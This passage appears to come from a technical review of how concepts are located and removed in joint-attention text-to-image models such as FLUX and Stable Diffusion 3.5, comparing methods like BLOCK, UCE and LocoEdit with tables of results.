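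The FLUX version of the test is harder to interpret. Each block passes its text vectors to the next, so a swap in one block may also change the text vectors in later blocks, unless the method restores the originals afterwards. Replacing the text in two FLUX blocks could therefore affect much more of the network than replacing it in two U-Net layers. The vectors from the neutral run also contain information about a different picture.

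The tests covered three models (PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA) and 1,279 targets: artists' styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. The important blocks were most concentrated in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, changing only two of the 57 blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score for copyrighted characters. Animals were harder to suppress than characters, landmarks or celebrities.

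The number of blocks needed also varied by artist. In PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues report that four of the 28 blocks were enough for about 80% of artists, but Picasso's style usually needed six to eight and Van Gogh's about 12. LocoGen had located Van Gogh's style in two of 16 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the two studies used different criteria.

Ranking blocks by attention contribution is a good shortcut but doesn't find the best set. The researchers also tried every group of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α. The best group lowered the CLIP score for style from 0.2255 to 0.2023, while the six highest-ranked blocks lowered it to 0.2061. The ranking achieved 84% of the best group's reduction and was about 28 times faster than trying every group.

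They then used the ranking to choose which blocks to train. To remove a style, they trained five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks to respond to an artist's name as if the prompt said "a painting". Across 30 artists, this removed styles about as well as training the whole model, preserved other styles better and used about 30% less memory. To teach the model a particular dog, they trained nine blocks. Compared with training the whole model, this produced pictures that followed new prompts more closely, and the model drew other breeds more accurately.

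These experiments support training fewer blocks, but they don't show how much the choice of blocks matters, because training five random blocks might also cause less damage than training all 28. Both experiments used only PixArt-α, so they don't test this kind of training in a model with joint attention.

### Heads that respond to a concept

FLUX has 1,368 attention heads. Zhang and colleagues measured each head's sensitivity to a word as the average attention weight the word receives from the 5% of image positions that attend to it most. Across 1,500 prompts naming 100 kinds of object, the most sensitive 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of the total sensitivity.

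They also blocked attention to the word "nude" in some heads. In their example, blocking it in the most sensitive 5% of heads removed the nudity, while blocking it in the least sensitive 99% did not. This resembles the ordered weakening test that Park and colleagues ran on Stable Diffusion, but the evidence from FLUX is a single example. Blocking the sensitive heads cuts off most of the attention to "nude", so these heads might also respond to many other words.

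The pattern across all heads does differ between words. A simple classifier identified the correct one of the 100 object classes in 98.7% of cases. But the training and test prompts named the same objects, so the classifier may have recognised the words rather than what the model would generate.

Zhang and colleagues used these patterns to find risky words in a prompt and reduce attention to them, especially in the sensitive heads. They tested this on FLUX with 100 explicit prompts:

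| Method | Sexual content detected, relative to the original model | LPIPS on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 66.7% | 0.28 |
| EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method | 61.3% | 0.28 |
| Reducing attention to risky words | 45.9% | 0.07 |

The new method removed the most sexual content and changed ordinary pictures the least. But the totals for sexual content include feet, armpits and bellies, and its lead was smaller for female breasts. These made up 40.5% of the original detections, and that figure fell to 18.0% with the new method, 21.6% with EraseAnything and 24.3% with UCE.

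### Text tokens that reflect the picture

Because text tokens read from the image, their vectors can show whether an object has appeared in it. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, using prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book", for which FLUX sometimes leaves out one of the objects. They recorded the keys of the object words and trained a linear classifier for each attention head to predict whether the object would be in the finished picture.

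In the early layers, where little image information has reached the text, the classifiers barely beat chance. In the middle layers, the best classifier reached 91.0% accuracy, and 300 heads exceeded 80%. This could not happen in a U-Net, because its keys are fixed.

To test control, the researchers subtracted the average key for objects that appeared from the average key for missing objects. They added the resulting direction to the keys of the object words during the first 15 of 30 denoising steps. The table gives the share of correct pictures from FLUX:

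| Objects in the prompt | No change | Missing-object direction | Random direction | Reversed direction | Missing-object direction in random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 81% | 92% | 84% | 72% | 82% |
| Four | 44% | 64% | 53% | 15% | 55% |
| Six | 18% | 40% | 30% | 2% | 17% |

Adding the direction that normally indicates a missing object makes the model more likely to draw the object. Reversing the direction makes omissions more common, which is strong evidence that the direction matters. However, a random direction in the same heads gave more than half of the improvement for six objects. The U-Net studies had no such control.

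Baek and colleagues also took 100 pictures with a missing object and changed the key of only one word. The missing object appeared in 70% of cases when they changed the key of the word for that object, and in 14% when they changed the key of the word for an object already in the picture. The method also improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, from 82% to 89% for two objects, but it sometimes produced too many copies of an object.

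### Reading concepts from attention outputs

The attention maps of a joint-attention model cover only the words in the prompt, and adding a word to get its map would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding concept tokens that attend to the image and to one another, while the prompt and image tokens do not attend to them. The method processes the concept tokens with the model's existing text weights, so it needs no training. The dot product between the attention outputs of a concept token and an image position measures how strongly the concept is present there.

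They tested the maps on real photographs, to which they added noise before passing them through FLUX. The scores measure overlap with outlines of the objects:

| Method | One main object | Several kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| DAAM on SDXL | 64.6% | 11.0% |
| Attention maps from FLUX | 59.9% | 27.0% |
| ConceptAttention on FLUX | 71.0% | 51.4% |

For photographs with one main object, the method received the object's name in advance. Its advantage over FLUX's own attention maps was larger for photographs with several kinds of object, which it had to tell apart. Comparing values instead of attention outputs gave an overlap of only about 30%, so it matters which part of a layer researchers examine as well as which layer they choose.

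The maps show that concepts are easy to read from FLUX's features, but Helbling and colleagues did not edit those features to control images. FluxSpace edits activations inside FLUX, though its effects were often barely visible in Ekin and Gandelsman's test.

### Replacing the layer before the image network

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* removes concepts before the text meets the image. Its method, BLOCK, replaces the layer that converts the text encoder's output into the vectors that the image network uses. The replacement is a transcoder, a small network that imitates the layer but represents each token with a few features:

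$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is a text vector, TopK keeps the 32 strongest features, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the output vector of one feature. A transcoder has the same design as a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts the output of the layer it replaces. Training needs only text vectors and the original layer's outputs, so the image network doesn't have to run.

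To remove a concept, BLOCK finds the features that its words activate and changes their output vectors so that the words produce the output of an empty token. Suppose "Van Gogh" activates features 1 and 2 at strengths 4 and 2, and the empty token activates features 3 and 4 at strengths 2 and 1. BLOCK replaces the output vector of feature 1 with half of feature 3's, and that of feature 2 with half of feature 4's. "Van Gogh" then produces

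$$4 \times \tfrac{1}{2}f_3 + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}f_4 = 2f_3 + f_4$$

which is the output of the empty token. If another painter's name also activates feature 1, its output changes too, so interference depends on how many features the concepts share.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, like SDXL, use a vector that summarizes the prompt to adjust features throughout the network. The researchers found they also had to replace the layer that processes this vector.

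BLOCK works like UCE's redirection to an empty prompt, but it acts before the text vectors depend on the image. The paper describes the change as impossible to remove, even by someone with full access to the model. That claim is too strong for openly released models, because a user could copy the original layer back from the unedited version.

### BLOCK compared with UCE and LocoEdit

The paper tested the removal of ten styles and 20 kinds of object, using LLaVA, a vision-language model, to classify the pictures. "Removed" is the share of pictures in which LLaVA did not choose the removed concept, and "kept" is the share in which it recognised other concepts of the same kind. The unedited rows follow from the accuracy that the paper reports for the original models:

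| Model and method | Styles removed | Styles kept | Objects removed | Objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, unedited | 37.9% | 62.1% | 5.7% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, LocoEdit | 41.5% | 59.2% | 37.9% | 85.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE | 61.8% | 61.9% | 84.5% | 82.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, BLOCK | 69.6% | 67.3% | 68.0% | 93.0% |
| FLUX, unedited | 68.2% | 31.8% | 4.7% | 95.3% |
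| FLUX, LocoEdit | 66.5% | 33.2% | 35.8% | 91.2% |
| FLUX, UCE | 67.4% | 34.8% | 87.5% | 82.3% |
| FLUX, BLOCK | 88.6% | 36.1% | 93.2% | 96.6% |

Unedited FLUX often fails to draw a requested style, so it would already score about 68% for style removal. Against that baseline, UCE and LocoEdit removed almost nothing, while BLOCK had a clear effect. For objects, UCE worked well on both models and beat BLOCK on Stable Diffusion 3.5, though it did more damage to other objects.

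LocoEdit's poor results are weak evidence against localisation. Because its usual search assumes fixed text vectors, the researchers instead looked for the three neighbouring layers whose removal most reduced the CLIP score on 100 ordinary captions. They then edited those layers, 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1 to 3 in FLUX, for every concept. These layers may matter for prompts in general without being the best place to control Van Gogh's style. Copying text vectors from a neutral run, as Zarei and colleagues do, could make the search more specific.

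The comparison also doesn't show whether BLOCK's advantage comes from its location or its sparse features. One of the layers BLOCK replaces is a linear projection, so researchers could apply UCE's formula there directly. If UCE then did as well as BLOCK, the location would explain the advantage.

BLOCK's lead over UCE and LocoEdit grew when the researchers removed up to ten concepts one after another, because the other two methods got much worse as edits accumulated. When the concepts were objects in FLUX, UCE and LocoEdit both lost 15 to 20 points by the tenth removal, on a score that weights removal and preservation equally. BLOCK declined gradually and stayed above 70%. UCE and LocoEdit did better when they removed all the concepts in a single edit, though BLOCK still led. It is therefore better for a developer to keep the full list of concepts and recompute the edit from the original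 model.

Prompts designed to bring back removed concepts still worked some of the time. One such attack, Ring-A-Bell, succeeded 58.1% of the time on the original Stable Diffusion 3.5, 43.4% after UCE and 25.2% after BLOCK. On FLUX, the figures were 28.4%, 24.5% and 15.6%. BLOCK was also less reliable at removing styles missing from the transcoder's training data. When that data covered only five of the ten styles, BLOCK removed those five 71.2% of the time and the other five 52.6% of the time.

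Preparing BLOCK took about 100 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 90 for FLUX. After that, removing a concept took about a second, and each picture took roughly half a second longer to generate.

### Which earlier findings carry over?

Infinity-8B builds a picture at increasingly fine scales instead of removing noise, and it uses fixed text vectors through cross-attention. On Infinity-8B, LocoEdit removed objects in 88.7% of pictures, compared with 37.9% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 35.8% on FLUX, but it also reduced recognition of other objects from 96.4% to 70.5%. The higher removal rate is consistent with LocoEdit depending on fixed text vectors, although the search for layers also differed. UCE removed objects more often on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX than on Infinity-8B (75.4%), so joint attention does not prevent closed-form edits from working.

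Low-rank sliders don't need fixed text vectors, because training can adapt them to whatever vectors reach each block. Both Concept Sliders and Measured Sliders worked on FLUX.

| Earlier finding | Evidence from joint-attention models |
|---|---|
| A few layers can control a concept | Supported for characters, landmarks and celebrities in FLUX, less so for animals |
| Only some heads matter for a concept | Supported by head selection for missing objects, and by one example of nudity |
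| Text directions and low-rank changes can adjust attributes | Supported on FLUX |
| Editing keys and values can remove a concept | Supported for objects, but not for styles in FLUX |
| A word has the same key and value throughout generation | Does not hold |
| Restoring one layer can bring back a concept after damage to the prompt | Not tested in these papers |
| A removed object can return when researchers supply its internal features | Not tested in these papers |
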